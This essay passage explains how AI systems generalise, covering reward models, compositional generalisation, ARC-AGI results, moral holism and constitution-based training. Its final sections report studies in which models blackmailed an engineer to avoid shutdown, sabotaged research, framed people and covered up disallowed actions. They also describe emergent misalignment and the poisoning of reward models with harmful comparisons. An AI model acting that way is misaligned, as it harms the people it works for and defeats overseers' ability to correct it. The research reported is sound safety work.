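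The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games played by a simulated player, which switched tools with these probabilities. After two failures, the models gave the hammer a 56% probability. Training by reward then made them more decisive. After one failure, the hammer's probability fell from 22% to 10%, and after two it rose from 56% to 77%. Reward training therefore didn't make the models keep choosing the key after two failures, even though the key usually works.

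The result was different when the original games rarely showed a timely switch. If the switch appeared in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, nine of ten training runs learned it when the model made 4 or 16 attempts per puzzle. If it appeared in one of every 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs learned it, and training reduced the already small chance of using the hammer by a quarter to a half. Reward can't strengthen a response that never occurs, as in Clay and colleagues' film-quotation experiment.

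Whether a switch was too rare to learn depended on the amount of training. The researchers counted the groups of attempts at the same puzzle in which at least one attempt would switch and win. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning to switch. With four to eight times more training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in one of 232 decisions.

Most runs learned to switch tools for all nine obstacles tested or for none. In one run, the probability of switching on one obstacle rose by 93 percentage points, although the model had never tried the alternative tool there during reward training. The model had learned something like "if the usual tool keeps failing, try the other one" and applied it where it had no successful case to copy, which counts against a strict version of premise 3. But the puzzles all share one structure, and the largest model had only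 85 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that a travel assistant would do the same when a booking keeps failing.

### Reward models and scarce comparisons

When no program can check the result, the reward often comes from a reward model, which also has to judge new cases by their similarity to old ones. Training fits the model's scores to people's choices between pairs of replies. If two replies have equal scores, training on a person's choice between them raises the preferred reply's score and lowers the other's. If the preferred reply already leads by two points, the adjustment is only about a quarter as large, because the scores already fit the choice well.

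A reward model trained on people's comparisons of replies can score similar replies fairly accurately. Its scores for other replies depend on how it generalises, and can be much too high or too low. Training then steers the system towards the highest-scoring replies, which favours those that the reward model overrates.

An invented example shows why searching harder makes this worse. Suppose every familiar reply is worth 0 and every unfamiliar reply is worth −2. The reward model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar replies and 3 for unfamiliar ones.

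| Replies tried of each sort | Average top score, familiar | Average top score, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 5.5 |

With two replies of each sort, the top familiar reply scores higher on average than the top unfamiliar one. With 100 of each, an unfamiliar reply almost always has the highest score. That reply is still worth only −2, but its score is high because it has the largest error.

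Something similar happened in early work on learning from human comparisons when researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed helped prevent this. For language models, the penalty for drifting too far from the starting model also helps, because it keeps replies closer to those that people have compared.

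Reward models can lose accuracy even after small changes to the text they judge. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes one that agreed with the recorded preference 72.3% of the time on familiar material. This fell to 65.7% when researchers replaced some words in the replies with random ones, and to 70.3% when they translated the prompts into other languages. The small drop after translation suggests that the model's measure of similarity depended only partly on the wording.

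Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models adjust to what a particular user asks for. They took 1,097 requests, produced four replies to each in different styles, and rewrote the request so that only one reply fitted. For example, one version of a question about armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models ranked the right reply first 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Because the requests state the preference, the results show how well reward models follow different preferences, not how well they judge new situations. Still, a reward model that often misses a stated preference seems unlikely to be reliable about an unstated one.

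### When people can trust their intuition

Human experts also rely on similarity. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed commanders of firefighting crews about difficult decisions and found that the commanders seldom compared options. Klein described a process he called *recognition-primed decision making*, in which a commander recognises a situation as typical, thinks of the action that usually works, and imagines carrying it out. The commander acts if the imagined result is good enough, and otherwise adapts the plan or thinks of another.

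Recognition also creates expectations based on past cases, and when these fail, people can notice that the current case is different. In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant's crew sprayed water on what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire, but the fire didn't respond as expected. The room was also too hot and too quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement.

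Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for work on errors of judgement, was more sceptical of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein nevertheless agreed on when to trust it. The environment has to be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and people need enough practice with good feedback to learn those cues. They thought firefighters and nurses could meet these conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts generally could not. They agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

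Plentiful feedback can still mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt patients' tongues without handwashing between patients, and so infected the people whose illness the doctor predicted.

AI systems can get far more practice than any firefighter, and when a program checks their work, the feedback is fast and usually accurate. An assistant that books trips can learn which tickets are valid this way. But if it learns from ratings that travellers give right after booking, the feedback can't reflect whether they arrived in time for the event they were travelling to, such as a funeral.

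## Recombining familiar parts

An assistant can handle a combination it has never seen if it understands the parts and how they fit together. People do this all the time with language. *Generalization without systematicity* (2017) gives the example of an invented adjective, "daxy", which someone who learns it can immediately use and understand in an unlimited number of sentences. Researchers call this ability *compositional generalisation*. It is the main reply to the argument that situations multiply faster than data, because a learner with it needs only enough data to learn the parts.

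### Twenty parts or a million combinations

Suppose each of 20 features raises or lowers the advantage of tonight's paid seat over tomorrow's free one by a fixed amount. Someone scores a trip to a routine meeting with none of the features, then 20 trips with one feature each. Subtracting the first score from each of the others gives each feature's effect.

Suppose the plain trip scores −14, which means the free seat is better. A funeral adds 34, a toddler subtracts 15 and a shared card subtracts 10. For a traveller with all three, the advantage is −14 + 34 − 15 − 10 = −5, so the assistant should take the free seat, although no scored trip had more than one of these features. The 21 scores give an answer for all 1,048,576 combinations, while a learner that treated every combination as a separate case would need a score for each.

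The method depends on three conditions:

- **The right answer really is built from the parts.** If a toddler makes a night flight harder only when the traveller is alone, adding fixed amounts gives wrong answers.
- **Training shows each part in varied company.** Otherwise some of the effects stay unidentified.
- **The learner finds the parts.** A network could fit the 21 scores by memorising each trip, and then its answers for other trips could be anything.

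Errors also add up. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, the prediction for three features has a standard deviation of about 5, and the prediction for ten features about 19. With a standard deviation of 5, the assistant can't be sure that the true score is below zero when the prediction is −5. Scoring trips that each have many features gives better estimates from the same number of trips.

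### Early failures

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks couldn't explain why people who can think one thought can also think others made of the same parts. Thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested networks with SCAN, a set of simple commands to translate into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes the best-known test. The training data used "walk", "run" and "look" in many kinds of command but "jump" only in its most basic form. The network then had to carry out longer commands that contained "jump".

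*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the networks were almost perfect when Lake and Baroni split the commands randomly between training and testing, but did very poorly on the "jump" test and on commands that needed longer series of actions. A fairer follow-up tested new arrangements of words the networks had already seen in several contexts, such as "jump around right". The networks did considerably better, but the researchers concluded that the networks still hadn't learned to combine the words systematically. A different type of network also did better, but its errors followed no pattern, which suggests that it hadn't fully learned any of the rules.

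*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) discusses one explanation for these failures, that standard training isn't designed for out-of-distribution cases such as "jump twice". One remedy is to process a command's structure separately from its content. "Jump twice" then becomes two familiar problems instead of one new one for a network that has seen "walk twice" and "jump". A network built this way did much better on SCAN than others of its type. Critics can object that it still doesn't generalise beyond its training distribution and so fails to explain how people do, which matters for psychology but not for a traveller who only needs the right answer.

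### Larger networks and more varied tasks

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) tested whether a network with no special design could learn to recombine parts. The main experiments used 16 modules, each a table of numbers. A task selected up to three modules, multiplied each by a strength, added them together and used the result as the weights of a small network. There are 696 ways to select up to three modules from 16, and far more tasks once the strengths vary. The network being tested received an input and a description of the task, and had to produce the same output as the small network would for that input.

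The largest networks scored an R² of 0.95–1.00 on tasks the researchers had held back. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. This held for all six ways of describing the task, including instructions in words and worked examples. With enough data, larger networks did better, although they can also memorise more. The number of training tasks the networks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world where an agent's reward combined several simpler rewards, which is closer to how a traveller's preferences might combine.

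They also proved that a network can approximate any set of tasks of this kind with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising all the tasks would take exponentially more neurons. The proof shows that such a network exists, but not that training will find it.

Performance depended heavily on which modules and combinations the networks saw in training. Networks failed on tasks with a module that training had left out. They did noticeably worse when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were very common. They also did worse when groups of modules never appeared together.

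Suppose hotel guests report how many degrees their room is from comfortable, but not whether it is too hot or too cold. Stuck heating gives a score of 4, a sunny window 3, and both together 7. Stuck air conditioning gives 4, a draught 3, and both together 7. If no room ever had a heating problem and a cooling problem at the same time, we can't tell from the scores whether stuck heating and stuck air conditioning would add up to 8 or cancel out to 0. A travel log has the same gap if business trips and family emergencies have no features in common.

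Redhardt and colleagues also found a way to check whether a network had identified the parts. They could usually work out which modules were active from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers when it did well on new tasks, but less reliably when it did badly. The same was true of programs that generate images from descriptions. A developer might be able to use this method to check whether a travel assistant keeps track of the funeral and the shared card separately.

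These experiments used artificial data and descriptions that always specified the task completely, unlike a request such as "Sort out the trip". With real data, people usually don't know what the parts are, so it is hard to tell whether training has covered them.

### Variety matters more than volume

Experiments on images suggest that more examples of the same combinations do little to help models with new ones. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 27–95% on unseen combinations when training had little variety. Adding images of familiar combinations didn't fix this, but adding variety helped. If a network represents a picture as the sum of a colour part and a shape part, a few combinations can determine the rest. For example, its representation of a blue ball equals that of a blue cube plus a red ball minus a red cube. In *Do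 Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), image generators were trained on some of the 32 combinations of eight colours and four shapes. With the number of images fixed, those trained on more combinations did better on the rest.

Having more parts to recombine can also help an AI handle new combinations. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, training on a third of the possible commands. When there were 180 possible commands, it succeeded on 85.1% of those it hadn't trained on. When there were only 48, it succeeded on 29% of those it hadn't trained on, although it still did well on the ones it had.

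Training examples of combining parts also have to be ones that no single part can solve. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) trained language models to find programs that explain given inputs and outputs. After training on one-step programs, or on random two-step ones, the models solved at most 2.2% of two-step problems in 64 attempts. With 100 two-step examples chosen to have no one-step shortcut, this rose to 17–25%, depending on the size of the model. "Reverse the list, then sort it" has a shortcut because sorting alone gives the same result. So does "double the number, then add two" if the only input shown is 2, since tripling it also gives 6. The gain shrank as more of the 100 examples were replaced with ones that had shortcuts.

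The travel assistant could see a thousand trips that involve both a funeral and a toddler and still learn little about how the two together affect the choice of seat, if the cheapest seat was right every time.

Recombination also can't supply a missing part. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on basic skills helped only weakly with harder tasks that also needed an untrained skill, and only modestly when the researchers put the formal problems into realistic language. An assistant that understands funerals and night flights perfectly would still need to learn separately about United's ban on AI agents.

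### New puzzles and games

The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that are new to the solver but require only simple ideas that almost everyone shares, such as objects and counting. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two ordinary people without training solved each ARC-AGI-2 task. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal.

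ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In one common failure, the models understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood how the whole game worked. By autumn, the leading models had nearly perfect scores, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
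| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on what a model can remember between moves. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that similar changes tripled GPT-5.6's score. But even 62.7% is far above the scores from the spring.

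GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. On 96% of levels, with its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. It wrote down each game's objects and rules in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan, which is close to what compositional generalisation requires.

Smaller systems have improved too. In the annual ARC Prize competition, entries run on limited hardware without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open model. For each game, its agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. The entry scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard without training on the test games.

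These results are strong evidence that current models can do more than match new cases to old ones. However, ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A player who opens the right door reaches the next level, but a travel assistant often gets no such feedback on its choices.

### Open problems in mathematics

An open mathematical problem is new in a stronger sense, because nobody knows the answer. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With nine points, a straight row gives eight pairs and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. Erdős found a finer grid that does slightly better for large n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the number of pairs grows no faster than n^(1 + ε), where ε shrinks to zero as n grows.

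OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its general-purpose models, which had not been trained specifically for mathematics, had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The proof is an impressive case of recombination. Erdős's construction can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries and so allow more pairs. Number theorists knew these systems well but were surprised that they mattered for this problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model didn't invent anything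 fundamentally new. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought that experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one. Most had believed the conjecture, so copying the prevailing opinion would have given the wrong answer.

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, and OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Problem followed in September. Current models clearly don't fail at a problem just because it is new.

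But mathematics has an independent check that everyday judgement lacks. If a model finds a correct proof in only 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, and a reliable checker will identify the correct proof. An assistant could also write 500 plans for a cancelled trip, but it would have to choose between them with a learned judgement that may have the same gaps. As with the reward model's scores for unfamiliar replies, the plan rated highest may be the most overrated.

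The standard for a proof also stays the same when the problem is new, whereas United's ban changed which travel plans were good.

### Are values built from parts?

SCAN commands and ARC-AGI games have parts because people designed them that way. Redhardt and colleagues' definition excludes tasks where the effect of each part depends purely on context. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues for *holism* about moral reasons, the view that a consideration can count for an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another, depending on the context. For example, having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but Dancy thinks that reason disappears if the lender turns out to have stolen the book from a library.

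Similarly, a colleague on the same flight is usually a small reason to choose it, but a strong reason against it if the traveller is secretly going to an interview with a rival firm. If the colleague is worth +5 on an ordinary trip and −30 on the way to the interview, no fixed amount fits both. A model that lets pairs of features interact can fit both, with +5 for the colleague and a further −35 when the colleague and the interview occur together. Holism of this kind rules out the simple sum with its 21 numbers, but not the pairwise model with 211. The number of cases needed approaches a million only if a feature's effect can depend on all the other features at once.

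Generalists, who think that morality rests on general principles, have two main replies. One is to describe the reasons more carefully. The reason to return the book may be that it belongs to the lender, which never applied to the stolen book. Likewise, "a colleague is on the flight" can be split into "there is welcome company" and "someone may discover a secret", each of which always counts in the same direction. The other reply, which Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have defended, is that a principle can include its own exceptions, so a rule can specify when borrowing gives a reason and when it doesn't.

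Dancy can respond that nobody has shown that the list of exceptions ever ends. More careful descriptions make it easier for a learning system to weigh the features, but the system first has to recognise that a colleague on a flight could expose a secret, and that again depends on the context.

### Do truths about values fit together?

Even if values have parts, it is unclear how far a system can infer missing ones from those it knows. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) starts from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is "some relatively simple web of truth out there in the world". If truths support one another, a model can use some of them to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data.

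Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a three-by-three grid contains a single x, in the left square of the middle row. Someone who has forgotten that the x isn't in the right-hand column can work it out from the facts that there is only one x, that it isn't in the top or bottom row, and that it isn't in the middle square on the right.

Value pluralists doubt that truths about values fit together like this. They think there are many distinct values, such as honesty and kindness, which can conflict and have no common unit of measurement. If two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is wrong, but someone can be right both that honesty favours telling a friend the truth and that kindness favours keeping quiet. Whichever they choose, they may reasonably regret what they gave up. A conflict in a model's data is therefore not necessarily an error, and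 a developer who removes conflicting values to make the data consistent may distort the data.

Queloz concludes that it will be harder for models to go beyond their training data on questions of value, not that it will be impossible. The argument is also weaker when an assistant only has to predict what someone wants. Whether a traveller would rather miss a meeting than a funeral is a fact about that person, and their past choices are evidence of it. Queloz accepts that a model could learn to predict which considerations people find relevant, but argues that people still have to decide for themselves which matters most in a particular case.

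Pluralism and holism are also separate claims. Someone could believe in many values and still think that each always counts in the same direction. The early twentieth-century philosopher W. D. Ross held roughly this view about duties such as keeping promises and not harming others. On Ross's view, a system could learn from a few cases which way each duty counts, but would still have to judge how strongly each one counts in a new case.

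People seem to like models' advice on moral questions. Queloz cites a study in which people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the ethicist who writes a *New York Times* column. But the study had no equivalent of a proof checker, so it measured what people thought of the advice rather than whether it was right.

### How people combine moral considerations

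Experiments suggest that people sometimes add up moral considerations and sometimes let one change the effect of another. In studies from around 1980, the psychologist Norman Anderson and others found that many people judged blame by roughly adding a wrongdoer's intent to the damage done. In 2009, Joshua Greene and colleagues found that one consideration clearly changed the effect of another in dilemmas where harming one person saves several others. People objected more when the person causing the harm used their own muscles, for example by pushing the victim, but only if the harm was a means of saving the others rather than a side effect.

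The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected about 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. In 2020, Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths used a neural network to find where a simpler model of these choices went wrong. They found, for example, that crossing the road illegally counted less against children than against adults.

These interactions involve only two or three features, which should make them easier to learn from limited data. But the researchers chose which features to vary, and an experiment that varies two features can't detect an interaction among five.

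Language models can represent interactions of this kind. Queloz describes Kaleido, a model that takes a situation, such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, lists the values at stake, and marks each as supporting the act, opposing it, or doing either depending on the context. But representing an interaction is easier than acting on it, as the PairPref tests showed when models wrote their own replies.

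## Training on reasons and principles

Suppose the assistant finds the email in which the traveller wrote "never another night flight". If the next sentence was "I nearly fell asleep driving home", a night flight is less of a problem when someone is meeting the traveller at the airport. If it was "the baby screamed for six hours", the traveller may not mind flying at night alone. Past bookings could fit both explanations, and it might take many more trips to tell them apart, while one sentence giving the reason can do it at once.

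This is why it is appealing to teach a system the reasons for a judgement as well as the judgement itself. A reason shows which feature matters, so it can apply to situations that no example covers, though it doesn't settle all of them. For example, neither sentence in the email shows whether the traveller would take a night flight to reach a funeral.

### How laws and contracts deal with gaps

Lawmakers have a similar problem, because they write rules before the cases arise. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly applies to an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it applies to a child's electric toy car. Hart used the term *open texture* for the way a rule's words fit familiar cases well but leave doubt about unusual ones.

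According to Hart, this happens because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and because their aims are partly unsettled. The people who banned vehicles from the park wanted quiet, but they had never considered whether to give up a little of it so that children could play with toy cars. In the formula for the best action, unforeseen facts correspond to missing states, and unsettled aims correspond to missing payoffs.

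The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought judges could often resolve such doubts by considering a rule's purpose. In one of his examples, a law bans sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who dozed off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest someone who has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but isn't asleep yet. Only the passenger broke the law as worded, but if its purpose was to stop people using the station as a bedroom, it was the person with the pillow who was doing what lawmakers wanted to prevent.

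So a rule's purpose can guide decisions in cases its wording doesn't cover. The toy car is harder, because wanting a quiet park doesn't settle how much noise to accept so that a child can have fun.

In 1992, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the work involved in *rules*, which lawmakers spell out in advance, and *standards*, which leave the details to whoever judges the case. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 hours to write and one hour to apply to each case, while a standard takes no time to write but five hours to apply. The rule saves four hours per case, so it saves time overall only after 250 cases. Standards are better suited to kinds of case that are each too rare to reach that number, even if together they account for a great many cases.

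A language model changes this calculation because it can apply a standard in seconds. But its judgements may still be poor, and people may find them hard to predict.

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't specify what each party should do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, since nobody can foresee everything and it costs too much to write down even what people can foresee. In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that reward functions have the same gaps for much the same reasons. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase that is in the way. A person hired for the same job would walk around the vase, even though it isn't in the contract, because laws and social norms supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems need some way to fill gaps as people in the society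 around them would.

### What developers write

Developers now write long documents that try to supply some of the missing terms. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith compare guiding Anthropic's models with clear rules and relying on the models' judgement. Clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are hard for a manipulative user to argue away. But situations often arise that the rules weren't written for, and following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose. Judgement adapts better to new situations but is harder to predict and check.

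Anthropic mostly favours judgement over rules for Claude, and tries to explain the rules it does set. Ideally, Claude would understand the considerations behind the rules well enough to work them out for itself, and to see what to do where they fail. Anthropic keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would be very serious, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. For instance, Claude should never give significant help with a bioweapons attack, however good the argument seems.

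They also expect unexplained rules to generalise badly. Suppose training teaches a model always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this isn't in the person's interest. The model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people, and act that way in other situations.

Askell and Carlsmith make an important exception to their preference for judgement. They ask Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even if it is confident that ethics requires doing so, because training may have given it mistaken values without anyone noticing. Contracts often do something similar by specifying who decides cases the terms don't cover.

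OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Developers and users can change many of the defaults, but nobody can override the most basic rules. OpenAI asks its models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording, and gives many examples of good and bad replies. Both companies therefore combine fixed limits with judgement, although Anthropic relies more on describing a character and OpenAI more on a chain of command.

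The two documents can explain why the assistant shouldn't charge a partner's card without permission or hide from an airline that it is an AI agent, but neither can determine which seat to choose for the funeral.

### How the text enters training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains models on the constitution. Language models write many documents about it, along with fictional stories about AIs that act on its principles. The new model learns to predict this text, just as it learns to predict text from the internet.

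The new model then trains on conversations, some of which Claude writes. Claude takes a section of the constitution and drafts a request from someone with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated material. It improves the request, answers it, and rewrites the answer to fit that section better. The new model learns to give the rewritten answer. After that, it trains by reward on a wide range of tasks.

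Models learned the facts about the constitution better from documents than from conversations with the same content. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models are used to learning facts from documents, while a conversation about unfamiliar facts may teach them to make things up when someone asks. In related work from the same month, Anthropic reported that alignment training generalises better when a model first learns its written specification.

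OpenAI described a different method, *deliberative alignment*, in 2024. Researchers gave a model a safety policy with each request and collected answers whose reasoning applied the policy well. They then removed the policy from the requests and trained the model to produce the same reasoning and answers. In a later stage, a second model with access to the policy scored new answers, and the researchers used those scores as the reward.

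A developer can also turn the principles directly into a reward. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to break Anthropic's constitution into 329 criteria, such as whether a reply overstates certainty or gives excessively harsh feedback. The reward is a weighted sum of a reply's scores on these criteria. The researchers estimated the weights from models' rankings of replies.

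Many of the criteria rarely or never mattered in the replies the researchers used, so the rankings showed little about the weights of those criteria, just as a log of trips without children can't show how much a child matters. The researchers therefore worked with only 89 of the 329. Moral holists would add that a fixed weight is wrong for many considerations unless the criterion itself describes the context.

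Even so, when Gaebler and colleagues penalised three models for sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to match the user's opinion, the models became less sensitive to users' opinions, including on topics left out of training. The models had 12–20 billion parameters.

### Does the training carry over?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's attempts to fix a problem that researchers found in 2025, when models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in tests of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues think this was mainly because nearly all its training in good behaviour consisted of ordinary chats, while in the tests it worked as an agent with tools such as email. In that setting, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from internet text about how AIs behave, including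 science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

Researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each version blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The amount of training text is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Additional training | Amount | Average rate of misbehaviour |
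|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with the right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more discussion of ethics in the answers | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The first set of training dilemmas was very similar to the tests, and the AI did the right thing in every example, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell much further when the AI also explained its choice in terms of ethics.

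Training on advice worked just as well as training on the larger set of dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, although the advice was much less like the tests. In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, without any tools. The model trained on advice also did best overall in a separate audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour, whereas training directly on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like these, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

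In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about good AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The benefit of the documents remained when the researchers then trained a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning.

These results count against the idea that a system can only copy the nearest past case. If it did, the near-copies of the tests should have helped most. But the results don't isolate the effect of reasons very well. To get answers with more discussion of ethics, the researchers told the model to be transparent, respect rules and leave final decisions to people, so these answers may have differed from the earlier ones in several ways. The quality of the advice also mattered. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution,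 the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

The tests also concern values that people already agree on. Hardly anyone thinks an assistant should blackmail an engineer, so the model had to apply a familiar norm in an unfamiliar setting. The results are good evidence that training on reasons helps models do this, but much weaker evidence that it helps with unsettled questions of value, such as whether attending a funeral by video counts as being there.

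Some evidence suggests that other fixes carry over too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But people had already noticed each problem and built a public benchmark to measure it. Anthropic also notes that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive reward training on other tasks.

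### Harmful lessons also spread

If a few million tokens of good advice can improve a model's behaviour in very different settings, bad examples might make it worse. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the AI didn't mention to the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

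In one version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The AI wrote the same kind of code, but training on it no longer made the model broadly harmful. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that the reason for an action affects what a model learns from it. Supplying an example for a class doesn't suggest malice the way hiding a flaw from someone who trusts the AI does.

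A model can learn to be harmful in general even when it only had to learn to write bad code. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, cite research that suggests why. A model can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but for a change of the same size to its internal numbers, the broad behaviour fits the training examples better.

Puri and Prakash looked for the same effect in reward models, which can pass their errors on to every system they train. They took an open reward model that had been trained on 26 million comparisons and trained it on 1,000 more, all about medical advice, with the harmful reply labelled as better. The original model never preferred the harmful reply in their tests. After the extra training, it did so in 86% of pairs across seven other fields, including law, sport and home safety. When the 1,000 comparisons were about financial advice instead,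 the figure was 97%.

A routine check might have missed the problem. On a standard benchmark for reward models, the two altered versions lost only about five points overall and still scored higher than another unaltered model.

The effect was weaker on questions less like requests for practical advice. The version trained on medical advice preferred the harmful reply 69% of the time when someone said they'd had enough of their husband, but only 1% of the time when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

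The researchers also trained a version of the reward model to prefer the politer of two sound medical replies. It still usually preferred sound advice to harmful advice, but it chose the harmful reply in 9.5% of pairs, and the average gap between the two scores shrank from 37 points to three. So narrow training can weaken a reward model's judgement even when the preference it teaches is harmless.

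Language models trained on the same harmful comparisons changed less than the reward models did. But it is hard to predict from these two sets of results how far a lesson will spread. Training on near-copies of the blackmail tests had little effect outside those tests, while training on 1,000 bad medical comparisons affected legal advice.

That unpredictability fits Lindsey's view in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies how models work internally, writes that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey also mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions that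 weren't allowed.

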